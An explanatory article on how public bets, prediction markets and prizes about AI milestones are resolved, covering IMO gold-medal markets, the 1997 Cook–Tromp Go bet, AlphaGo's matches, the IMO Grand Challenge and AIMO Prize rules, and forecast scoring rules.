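# Disputes over resolution criteria in public bets on AI benchmark breakthroughs

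## How a bet on an AI milestone is settled

People bet in public on when artificial intelligence will pass a particular test, and sponsors offer prizes for building a system that passes it. Each bet or prize has resolution criteria, the written terms that decide whether it ends in yes or no, and a resolver, the person or body that applies them. The same event can settle one bet as yes and another as no. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a system that had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, exactly the gold-medal threshold according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). On Manifold, a website where people trade on such questions with play money, the IMO line of *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* paid out as yes. A second Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*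 (2025), paid out as no on 29 July because both companies had used unreleased systems and no publicly available model had come close.

The IMO is a yearly contest in which teams of six school students from each country work on six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth seven points, and the contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8% of them win gold, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of its result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* points out that the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants did. Gold therefore does not represent a fixed level of difficulty.

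The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. Bets on ARC-AGI are usually settled by the percentage of puzzles solved. For example, Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition*, a real-money market on a bundle of AI events, set the threshold at 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025.

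### Who declares the verdict

In a bet between two people, the bettors usually decide the result themselves. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, made such a bet in 2022 on whether an AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with their reputations as forecasters at stake. If two bettors disagree about the result, no outsider has the authority to decide unless they named one beforehand.

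A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Manifold lets any user open a market, and its founders, James, Stephen and Austin, listed "the market creator decides how the market resolves" as one of its differences from older exchanges. Manifold may cancel a market or overrule a resolution that breaks its guidelines, but in ordinary cases the creator reads the evidence, answers objections in the comments and decides the outcome.

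Real-money exchanges do not let a single user decide the outcome. At Kalshi, an American exchange, staff apply the rules in each contract to information from the source that the contract names, which takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Other users then have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If that is also challenged, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA debate the question for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours. A user who proposes the wrong outcome, or proposes too early, loses the bond. The procedure relies on users having money at risk, and does not require voters to know any mathematics or machine learning.

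Users of forecasting platforms don't trade contracts. On Metaculus, they enter probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, and only the site's administrators can resolve a question. Besides yes and no, administrators can choose "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" when events have made one of the question's assumptions false. Questions resolved in either of these two ways aren't scored, so a badly worded question may not count toward a forecaster's record.

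A prize's sponsor, or a committee it chooses, judges whether an entry has met the terms. XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the $10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in 2023. The Oxford Mathematical Institute reported that half of the fund is for the first "publicly-shared" model capable of winning IMO gold. In expert surveys, researchers ask people in a field for a probability or a date, usually with nothing at stake, and the survey is complete once the answers are in. Anyone who later compares those answers with events, often years afterwards, becomes the resolver and has to decide what the milestone in the questionnaire meant.

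Resolvers also rely on one another's decisions. Where possible, the creator of the "publicly accessible" market planned to resolve it the same way as a much larger market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. That market would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky, who had a private bet on the question, acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One person's reading of that bet could therefore decide the outcome for many traders who had no part in it. The two men had taken their conditions largely from the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest that researchers had set for AI systems.

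### The headline and the terms beneath it

A trader who opens a market sees its headline first. One Kalshi contract was headlined *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which a reader could fairly take to cover any AI from any company. The resolution criteria in the contract's full terms, Kalshi's *IMOAI*, were narrower. The contract paid only if somebody had won the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize by the specified date. The terms also named the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets as the resolution source, meaning the web page, organisation or publication that serves as evidence for the verdict. The AIMO prize is open only to publicly shared models, so a company could reach a gold-medal score with a private system, and make the headline look true, without triggering payment through that prize.

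Forecasting sites warn about the gap between a question's headline and its criteria. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules before they buy, because the title only describes the question. Metaculus' *Question Checklist* has reviewers check that the headline does not make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. Neither precaution helps when the headline and criteria agree but both miss what the bettors had in mind. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such a question "misaligned", meaning that its literal terms no longer match its intent. A proxy for what people care about does no harm as long as it tracks the real thing. Credible press reports, for example, are normally a safe way to settle a bet on an election.

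In the "publicly accessible" market, public access was a stand-in of this kind. The market's creator explained in the comments that it was meant to minimise the information that could pass from the contest to the model. If outsiders could already use a model when the problems came out, its developer could not have trained it on the solutions. The creator later wondered whether it would have been better to ask if an AI would produce its solutions on the days of the exam. An unreleased model that a company ran as soon as the problems came out, without access to the answers, would meet that aim but fail the written condition. Traders had fair notice, however, because the creator had said in February 2025 that internal tools such as AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's earlier system for formal proofs, would not count.

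Very short criteria cause a different problem, because the resolver is still writing them while people trade. The rule for Manifold's market on several olympiads was little more than a requirement that the AI win gold in the competition before the end of 2025. Traders asked what would happen in physics, where, as one of them pointed out, experiments carry 20 of the 50 points and an AI with no score for them could hardly win gold. The creator replied that, as far as they knew, the exams were pen-and-paper only.

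The sites differ on whether to follow the text or the intention when the two conflict. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the text wherever it can, reasoning that a forecaster who read it carefully should not get a poor score for failing to guess what the author meant. Polymarket may publish clarifications after trading has begun, but they cannot change the "fundamental intent" of the question. The creator of the "publicly accessible" market promised to look for a consensus among users if a case became complicated. Following the text makes verdicts easier to predict, but sometimes produces one that neither side would have chosen. A resolver who follows intention has to establish what it was, while people on both sides stand to gain from the answer.

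### Conditions that recur

Most disputes about AI milestones concern a small set of conditions. Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered nearly all of them, and its choices appear in brackets after each condition.

- Deadline: the date by which the result must occur or become public (reliable publications had to report it within a month of the contest).
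- Time limit: how long the system may work on the test (four and a half hours for each set of three problems, as for the students).
- Compute cap: a limit on the hardware, running time or money that the system may use (none, apart from the clock).
- Form of answer: a formal proof, in a language such as Lean in which a computer checks every step, or a natural-language proof, in ordinary mathematical prose that people grade (either).
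- Openness and disclosure: whether outsiders must be able to use the system, and how much its makers must reveal about the test (no requirement that the system be public).
- Freshness of the test problems: whether the system could have met the problems or their solutions before (no earlier access, and no internet during the test).
- Choice of judge: who decides that the answers are good enough (no named grader, only the reliable publications).

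Changing one condition of a bet can reverse its outcome. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* covered the same contest with the same time limit, but it also required the developers to have released the model, or described it in detail in a public paper, before the contest began. The time limit matters just as much. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems needed two to three days of computation, as Luong and Lockhart record, and experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems earned 28 points, a silver-medal score. Even with a gold-medal score, they would have failed any bet that held them to the students' time limit. The 2025 system worked in natural language and finished within the limit.

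In 2025, the olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists, who had to agree on every score. The IMO confirmed that the submitted answers were correct but did not validate the system or the process behind them, which a bettor might also want checked. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* called both medals unofficial, so a strict reader of the words "win a gold medal" could have argued that neither counted.

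In remarks reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the mathematician Terence Tao gave the general reason why such details matter. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the six students work together, submits only their best solutions, or quietly withdraws the team if none is any good. The students would still write every answer, but a team that might miss bronze under normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these changes. In another variation, the students get only four and a half hours by the clock but spend them in a machine that gives them months or years to think. A company does something similar when it runs many copies of a model in parallel. A time limit alone would allow this, which is why a compute cap is a separate condition.

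A late deadline leaves time for careful grading and publication, but it also allows the solutions to spread online and into training data. The creator of the Manifold market with the long list of rules chose one month as a compromise.

### How forecasters are scored

Once the resolver has declared a verdict, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over several events it is the average of those squares, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out:

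Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives 92% to an event that happens and 34% to one that does not. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.08² = 0.0064 and 0.34² = 0.1156, and the score is their average, 0.061. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the natural logarithm, so a forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and doubling the probability given to the outcome adds one bit. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened therefore scores one bit higher than one who gave 40%.

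Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

The Brier score penalizes a confident mistake by at most 1 on a single question, while the logarithmic score's penalty has no limit. If an event fails to happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% get almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

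A single question is weak evidence of skill under either scoring rule. If events each have a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% will beat one who always says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score per question, while the standard deviation of that gap on a single question is about 0.09. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Few people have forecast nearly that many AI milestones, and because both formulas treat the resolver's verdict as the truth, one wrong verdict can substantially change a score based on so few questions.

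## Go: the 1997 Shodan bet and AlphaGo's first matches

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, Go programs still lost to ordinary club players, and people who followed computer Go began to bet on how long that would last.

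Amateur Go players work down through the kyu grades to 1-kyu, then up from 1-dan (in Japanese, shodan) to 2-dan and so on. Professionals have a separate dan scale. In a game between unequal players, the weaker one can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, each of which makes up for roughly one amateur rank. The scales vary from place to place, so "a program of 1-dan strength" had no single definition. According to computer-go.info, a website that covers events for Go programs, a dan rank on the online server KGS was slightly weaker than the same rank in Europe.

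### From a survey question to a bet

In 1997, Darren Cook, a British software developer living in Tokyo, asked Go programmers and others when a 1-dan program would first appear and when a program would beat the world's best players, according to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). John Tromp, a Dutch researcher who was then a 1-kyu player, found the answers optimistic and wondered whether people would still give them with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet on his own prediction, "I won't be beaten in a 10 game match before the year 2011", and Cook accepted.

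It is unclear how close Go programs were to shodan in 1997. The site computer-go.info rates the strongest of them at about 1-kyu, one rank below shodan. But its list of matches includes a 1998 game in which a 5-kyu amateur gave HandTalk, a leading program, 20 handicap stones and won. He had spent many games looking for its weaknesses, and the commercial version may have been weaker than the tournament version. Even so, a 1-kyu program should not lose to a 5-kyu player after receiving 20 stones.

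The Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, had a claim on whether a computer would become Go champion before 2020. The claim stood at about 60% in August 1997, according to Finney's (1997) mailing-list post *Re: Computers and games*. Finney took this to mean that the exchange's players did not expect a computer champion soon.

Tromp's offer made the bet depend on the observable result of a match against him rather than on a rank that nobody could define. The drawback was that he could improve, and by 2010 he had been a European 2-dan for years, two ranks above his level when he made the bet. A program could now reach 1-dan, which was all that Cook's survey had asked about, and still lose to him.

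### How Cook and Tromp filled the gaps

The original terms fixed the stake, the deadline and the number of games, and let Cook use "any program on any hardware you can bring to the playing site". They set no time limit for the games and no limit on the computer's power, so Cook and Tromp had to agree on both in the last months of 2010.

They decided to play in London in the last four days of December, alongside the London Open, a tournament for human players. The tournament's schedule had room for seven games, though Tromp had hoped for eight. The shorter match helped Cook because Tromp had bet only that he would not be beaten. In a ten-game match, a 5–5 draw would have been enough for Tromp, and a program would have needed six wins. A program exactly as strong as Tromp would manage that 38% of the time, but it would win a seven-game match 50% of the time. For a program with a 40% chance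 of winning each game, the figures are 17% and 29%.

The first plan was 40 minutes per player plus 20 seconds per move, but the familiar Go servers did not support that kind of timing. A flat 40 minutes was too short because an operator had to relay moves between a physical board and the computer, which at five seconds a move would take 20 minutes in a 240-move game. The two men settled on the London Open's limits of 90 minutes each, then overtime at 20 moves per five minutes.

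Hardware took longer to settle. The 1997 wording ruled out a remote computer, since Cook had to bring the machine with him. Cook took it to allow what "a serious computer nerd might have at home", which could include two networked high-end machines but not a cluster of 20. Tromp accepted a cluster and agreed to cap the hardware's value at $5,000. By 18 December they had also agreed that the computer had to be in the room for the first two games, but that Cook could connect to a remote one for the other five. This set aside the original bet's only hardware rule, again to Cook's advantage. Because Tromp had consented to a change that could hurt only him, neither man had grounds for a dispute.

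Cook could choose any program whose author cooperated. Zen was probably the strongest program available, but its author had said that it would not take part. Cook used Many Faces of Go, which David Fotland, its author, was willing to let play.

Tromp won the first four games, on 28 and 29 December, and collected the $1,000. Accounts disagree about where the program ran. The British Go Association's *London Open 2010* describes Cook running it on his laptop, while a participant in the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010) reported during the match that the third game ran on Amazon's cloud service. Both setups fit the compromise over hardware, since the cloud machine was not a supercomputer. Forum members compared the rented capacity to a single processor with between four and ten cores.

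Computer-go.info lists the match as seven games, which is consistent with Tromp playing on to a fourth win. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes it as best of five, which cannot be right because the match would have ended at his third win. The confusion may have come from the 2012 rematch, which was best of five. An earlier version of the association's history, in Diamond and Manning (2016), *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, also named Zen as the program that lost in 2010. The later version corrects this to Many Faces of Go.

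Under the original ten-game terms, Tromp would have needed one more win after a 4–0 lead to settle the bet, although a program of equal strength would have had only a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six remaining games.

The result was weak evidence on Cook's survey question. One forum member reasoned that a 1-dan player should win about 1.3 games out of four against a 2-dan, so a program that won none had performed below 1-dan. Another replied that four games were too few to show this. The arithmetic supports that reply, since a player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game loses four in a row about 20% of the time. More than a year later, the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) noted that nobody had formally resolved when computers would reach "international shodan".

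### The rematch and a miss of one year

After his win, Tromp said he would not repeat the bet because he expected to lose within a couple of years if programs kept improving at the same rate (International Go Federation, *Flying Finn wins London Open*). In January 2012 he played again, this time against Zen and for no money. He won the first game and lost the next three.

| | December 2010 | January 2012 |
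|---|---|---|
| Program | Many Faces of Go | Zen |
| Format | Best of seven, in London | Best of five, online |
| Time per player | 90 minutes, then 20 moves per five minutes | 90 minutes, then overtime |
| Hardware | Computer in the room for two games, remote computer allowed afterwards | One computer in Japan with two six-core processors |
| Stake | $1,000 | None |
| Result | Tromp won 4–0 | Zen won 3–1 |

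Zen won without exceptional hardware. Its author apparently thought this version would be half a stone to one stone weaker than the one playing on KGS, according to a post by hyperpape (2012) in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*. Opinion on the forum had shifted toward the computer. In a poll before the 2010 match, 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp and seven picked the computer. In 2012, 24 of 39 picked Zen, and the most popular choice was 3–1, the actual score.

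Zen completed its win on 16 January 2012, New York time, a year and sixteen days after the deadline in the bet. The record of the bet shows only that Tromp was right and Cook was wrong. Someone who in 1997 expected programs to overtake Tromp in 2012 would have won the same $1,000 by betting on Tromp's side as someone who expected it in 2060, and someone who expected it in 2010 would have lost as much by betting on Cook's side as someone who expected it in 1999. An accuracy score calculated from the verdict doesn't reflect these differences either. If Cook and Tromp had each written down a date, an error of about a year in a forecast made 13 years ahead would have looked small. Tromp had bet only that programs would not overtake him before 2011, though a member of the 2012 thread joked about hiring him as an investment adviser because he had predicted the year correctly.

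Even the one-year figure depends on when somebody arranged a test. Zen had reached 3-dan on KGS by 2010, and computer-go.info observed before the London match that this rank suggested it could beat Tromp. But the site cautioned that Zen rarely met the same opponent more than twice on KGS, whereas a person preparing for a long match could study its weaknesses. Zen might therefore have lost in 2010 too. Since its author kept it out, the bet tested the strongest program Cook could get, and Zen might have reversed the result if its author had let it play.

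### The Ing Prize

A far larger prize had already expired unclaimed in 2000. From the 1980s, the Ing foundation, set up in Taiwan to promote Go, sponsored a yearly tournament for programs, and the winner could play against people for further money. The Taipei Times (2006) described the prize as US$1 million for the first program to beat a human professional, but the actual conditions were stricter.

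A program first had to win that year's computer tournament, then play three young players with a large handicap in its favour. If it won at least two of the three games, it earned a prize and played again with fewer stones, according to computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998). Prizes rose from NT$100,000 (Taiwan dollars) for the largest handicap to NT$40 million for an even match. Smart Games, the website of Many Faces of Go developer Fotland, says the top prize required four wins out of seven against a top professional. The British Go Association's history says the opponents were inseis, or trainee professionals, at every level. Fotland's version is probably more reliable, because he entered the contest many times and lists the terms for each handicap.

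The prize's value in US dollars depends on the exchange rate. Smart Games gives about US$1.6 million, which matches the rate of 25 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar that it uses for the smaller prizes. At 32 to the dollar, closer to the rate in 2000, the prize was worth US$1.25 million. "Over a million" is correct at either rate.

No program came near the top prize. HandTalk won the challenge at 11 stones in 1997, and no program improved on that. Smart Games calls this a handicap of ten moves because it counts the extra moves rather than the stones. The last chance at the top prize came in Guiyang, China, in November 2000. A program named Wulu beat the rest of a field of 14, then lost all three games to local youngsters with a nine-stone handicap in its favor, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*.

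Fifteen years later a program beat a professional in even games, but the match would not have met the Ing terms even if the offer had still been open. The program had not qualified through a tournament, and its opponent was not among the world's best players.

### AlphaGo's formal and informal games

That program was AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind. It used neural networks, trained partly on millions of positions from human games, to suggest moves, and searched possible continuations to choose among them. From 5 to 9 October 2015 it played Fan Hui, a professional 2-dan who had just become European champion for the third year running. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed.

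Diamond and Manning record two five-game matches, one played in the mornings and one in the afternoons. In the morning games, each player had one hour and then three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player used up a period only by taking longer than 30 seconds over a move. In the afternoon games, players had only the three overtime periods. AlphaGo won all five morning games and three of the five afternoon games. Google DeepMind's paper in *Nature* treats the morning games as the formal match, and the two sides had agreed beforehand that only those games would decide it. Without that agreement, 5–0 and 8–2 would both be fair summaries of AlphaGo's result, and a bet on a clean sweep could have been resolved either way.

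The gap between the two scores does not show that AlphaGo was weaker at speed. If the time limits made no difference, two losses in ten games would both fall among the five fast games 22% of the time. After the second formal game, Fan thought he would instead do better with longer time limits, because AlphaGo moved quickly and left him less time to think during its turns.

In the match, AlphaGo also ran on hardware that cost far more than Cook and Tromp's $5,000 cap; computer-go.info lists 1,202 processors. A bettor who cared about what a program could do on an affordable machine would have learned little from the score.

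### Forecasts made while the result was secret

Jon Diamond, the association's president, telephoned Manning to ask if he was free that week but would not tell him why. Google DeepMind told Manning about the match only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The company announced the result on 27 January 2016, 110 days after the last game, when *Nature* published the paper. The delay confused some journalists, and a report by Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, placed the match in January.

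During those months, anyone outside a small circle who forecast when a program would first beat a professional was forecasting something that had already happened. One such forecast survives from Metaculus, where *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) put that question to users on 22 December 2015. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the forecast stood at 30% "before the Fan Hui match" and 90% afterwards. But Fan had lost ten weeks before the question opened, so the forecast moved because of the announcement, not the match itself.

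The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters misjudged the technology. They lacked a fact that Google DeepMind's staff, Fan and Manning all had. The secrecy still lowered their baseline score on Metaculus, which averages over the whole time the question was open. The community finished at 90% on a question that resolved to yes, but scored −4.4, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have earned.

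The announcement did not settle the question either. According to Astral Codex Ten, there was some debate about whether the match was official enough to count. The headline also specified 2016, but Fan had lost in 2015. A resolver could have accepted a win that became public in 2016 or required a new one. Metaculus resolved the question to yes on 15 March 2016. By then AlphaGo had beaten another professional in public, so both readings of the date gave the same answer.

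If a question's deadline had been 31 December 2015, by contrast, a resolver looking at the public evidence on New Year's Day would have said no, and the *Nature* paper would have contradicted that verdict 26 days later. The verdict would have been wrong only if the criteria required the win to happen, rather than become public, by the deadline. An allowance for late reports helps only if it is long enough, and the one-month limit in Manifold's olympiad market, applied to the Fan Hui match, would have run out in early November.

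The delay between the match and its announcement hardly matters for long-range forecasts. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine might need ten years to win without a handicap, a remark that Google DeepMind (2016) reprinted for the press. He was wrong by more than eight years whether one counts to the match or to the announcement.

### The terms for Lee Sedol

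Google DeepMind arranged AlphaGo's next match in public, against Lee Sedol of South Korea, whom the company called the top player of the past decade. The press release of 22 February 2016 set out five even games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March, under Chinese rules, with 7.5 points of compensation for the player who moved second. Each side had two hours and three overtime periods of 60 seconds. The winner would receive $1 million, which would go to charity if AlphaGo won. The release stated no hardware limit. The dates were fixed in advance and every game was broadcast live, so each result was public as soon as the game ended.

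Forecasters could start before all these terms were public. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February, and from 9 February its users thought an AlphaGo win more likely than not. The question stayed open until 12 March, when Lee had already lost at least two games, which makes their final forecast of 98% less impressive. One participant noticed that the question could have resolved to no, regardless of AlphaGo's strength, if Lee had turned down the invitation.

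AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. It had secured the match after three games, but the two sides had agreed to play all five, and Lee won the fourth. A bet on the winner was therefore decided three days before a bet on the exact score.

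## Gold at the mathematical olympiad: the prize rules and how the machines were tested

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, and its rules did not say what a machine would have to do to earn a medal. Google DeepMind and Lee Sedol only had to settle details such as the time limits for their match, because Go is already a game for two players. Two outside groups wrote their own rules for the olympiad, the IMO Grand Challenge in 2019 and the AIMO Prize in 2023, but they disagreed about what an answer should look like and who should judge it. The first systems to reach a gold-medal score satisfied neither set of rules.

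### The IMO Grand Challenge

Daniel Selsam, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, started the Grand Challenge with a committee of other researchers. They wanted someone to build an AI that could win gold at the olympiad. The IMO Grand Challenge website called its rules a preliminary proposal:

- Form: the AI receives each problem in Lean and returns a proof in Lean.
- Checking: Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, must be able to check each proof within ten minutes.
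- Credit: a proof earns full marks or nothing, whereas a student can earn some of the seven points for partial progress.
- Time: the AI has four and a half hours for each set of three problems, with no other limit on computing power.
- Openness: the developers release the system as open source before the first day of the contest, and others must be able to reproduce its results easily. The AI cannot use the internet.

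To win, a system needed enough points under these rules for a human gold medal.

Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, asked, not too seriously, whether human judges would then be unable to say why Lean's solution deserved gold. Selsam replied that the rules were a compromise between two aims. He wanted everyone to agree on the scoring in advance, and he feared that with human judges it would be hard to prevent a controversy afterwards. He also wanted to preserve the spirit of the olympiad, which rewards ideas. If a program reached gold by brute calculation, with low-level proofs that nobody could follow, he would be inclined to see this as a flaw in the test rather than an advance in AI.

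The ten-minute limit served the second aim by restricting how long and mechanical a proof could be. A human judge spends roughly the same time on a student's solution. If an AI relied on an advanced technique, its team would have to include verified proofs of every fact the technique depends on, and Lean would have to check them all within the same ten minutes. Selsam noted that the committee could shorten the limit if it wanted proofs closer to human ones.

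Lean proofs can also cite theorems from mathlib, a large library that volunteers maintain. Selsam first planned to let entrants use only results that a student could cite or would find too obvious to mention. Other participants objected that cutting the library down would take a lot of work for little benefit, and he dropped the idea within two weeks.

A harder problem remained because many olympiad questions ask the contestant to find something, such as a number or a set of integers, while Lean checks proofs of statements. Suppose a question asks how many roots an equation has, and the formal version asks for a proof that exactly one number n equals the number of roots. A program can define n as "the number of roots of the equation" and prove the statement without finding out what n is. Miroslav Olšák pointed this out in a three-year discussion that *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020) had started.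 The first problem of the 2023 olympiad had the same weakness, since it asked which integers satisfy a certain condition and a program could have repeated the condition as its answer.

Olšák's remedy was to write the correct answer into the formal statement and ask the AI only for the proof. Joseph Myers, a former gold medallist who helps to select olympiad problems, had suggested this as an "easy mode", but insisted that anyone using it should not claim to have solved the actual problem. If the AI had to find the answer itself, he expected a person to check that it was explicit enough. The committee never chose between these options, so the scoring still needed some human judgement, which the rule was meant to exclude.

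The openness rule was meant to let others reproduce the winning system and learn from it. By May 2021 Selsam doubted that the rule would last. In *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, a thread that Rute (2021) began, Selsam wrote that full release might not be feasible if the winner was one organisation's billion-dollar model, and that the committee would then have to adjust the rules. He also loosened the requirement for formal proofs, betting that if a team won with natural-language proofs, the committee would agree that it had won the challenge.

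Few people expected that at first. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, had been 99% sure that the first solution would be formal. After Google introduced Minerva, a language model for mathematical problems, he lowered his estimate to 80%. In January 2023 Selsam called formal proof the underdog. He argued that formal systems needed a lot of tedious human work that nobody had much incentive to do, while language models improved simply by getting bigger.

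By then the committee had stopped working. Kevin Buzzard, a member, confirmed in August 2023 that it had not done anything in years, and told a researcher who wanted to enter with a different proof language that "anything goes right now". The Kalshi contract on an IMO gold medal depended partly on what this committee said.

To fill the gap, Myers proposed four conditions meant to keep entrants honest. First, developers should finish all coding and training before the contest, so that the system cannot have learned from published solutions. Second, marking should follow public criteria that outsiders can apply. Third, entrants should announce in advance that they are taking part, because otherwise the public hears only about the attempts that went well. Fourth, for formal entries, independent people should agree beforehand that the Lean version of each problem matches the original. In January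 2023 he thought no existing claim of AI success on olympiad-like problems met the first, third or fourth condition.

### The AIMO Prize

Under the principles in the AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, a model must read the problems in the same format as human contestants and write solutions that people can read and an expert panel can grade by the usual olympiad criteria. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, identified this as a big difference from the Grand Challenge. These rules remove the need to translate the problems and let a grader see at once whether an answer is explicit, but they also bring back the human judges whom Selsam had wanted to avoid.

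The AIMO Prize offers a $5 million grand prize to the first AI model that enters an AIMO-approved competition and performs at a standard equivalent to IMO gold. The entrant must also have complied with AIMO's protocol for sharing the model publicly by the time of the award. The prize runs independently of both the olympiad and the Grand Challenge. A company that tests its own system on the IMO problems and announces a gold-medal score cannot win on that basis unless AIMO has approved the contest.

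Both sets of rules require openness, but with different deadlines. The Grand Challenge required release before the contest, which also helped to show that the system had not learned the answers. AIMO lets an entrant wait until the award, so a company could compete with a private model and decide whether to share it after winning. AIMO needs an early deadline less because it runs its own contest and can give entrants fresh problems.

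XTX Markets required openness to encourage people to do their research openly. Electronic Specifier's *$10 million artificial intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a member of AIMO's advisory committee, who welcomed the condition because public research "will lead to faster and more efficient progress".

The other half of the fund pays for smaller progress prizes on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. XTX Markets (2024) opened the first in April 2024 with $1.048 million in prizes. It drew 1,161 teams, and Team Numina won $131,072, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Rute (2024) noted in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* that the organisers raised the second contest to national olympiad level, with 100 new problems.

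These contests have a compute cap, unlike the Grand Challenge. Entrants submit their programs, and Kaggle runs them offline on its own hardware. In the second contest, each program had five hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics cards to answer 50 problems, or six minutes each on average. For the third contest, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a forum post, put the practical limit at roughly the size of a compressed gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. By 1 December 2025 the best entry had answered 38 of 50 problems. The post listed prizes of $270,000 for first place and a further $1,589,248 for reaching 47.

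A cap like this lets a small team compete with a large company, but the scores then understate what the best available systems can do. Unlike the grand prize, the progress prizes require only whole-number answers that a computer can mark, so a program can win without writing a proof.

More than 4,000 teams took part in 2026, and AIMO awarded over $2.5 million, according to *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), published by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. That is about half the value of the grand prize, so the grand prize was evidently not awarded.

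### 2024: one point short of gold

The first system to come close to gold wrote its proofs in formal languages. In July 2024 Google DeepMind ran two programs on that year's problems. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. AlphaGeometry 2, which uses its own language for geometry, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Gowers and Myers gave all four proofs full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42.

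The Grand Challenge's rule against partial credit made gold harder for an AI than for a student. The cutoff that year was 29. A student with four complete solutions had 28 points and needed only one more, which a useful first step on either of the other problems might have earned. An AI could score only in multiples of seven, so it would have needed a fifth complete solution.

The systems also did not meet two other conditions of the Grand Challenge. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) notes that they solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Google DeepMind also had not released the systems.

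The translation into formal language was a less obvious concession, because a translator has choices. For example, "positive integer" can correspond to several types in Lean, some of which may suit a particular program better than others. *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a set of guidelines for such translations, recommends against letting each entrant produce its own version, because this could introduce bias and because human contestants normally get only one version in each language. AlphaProof did have to find the answers to the "determine" questions itself, so its result was not achieved in easy mode.

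### 2025: two systems at the cutoff

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a system that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs. Each system solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. That score would decide the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, said its system worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access.

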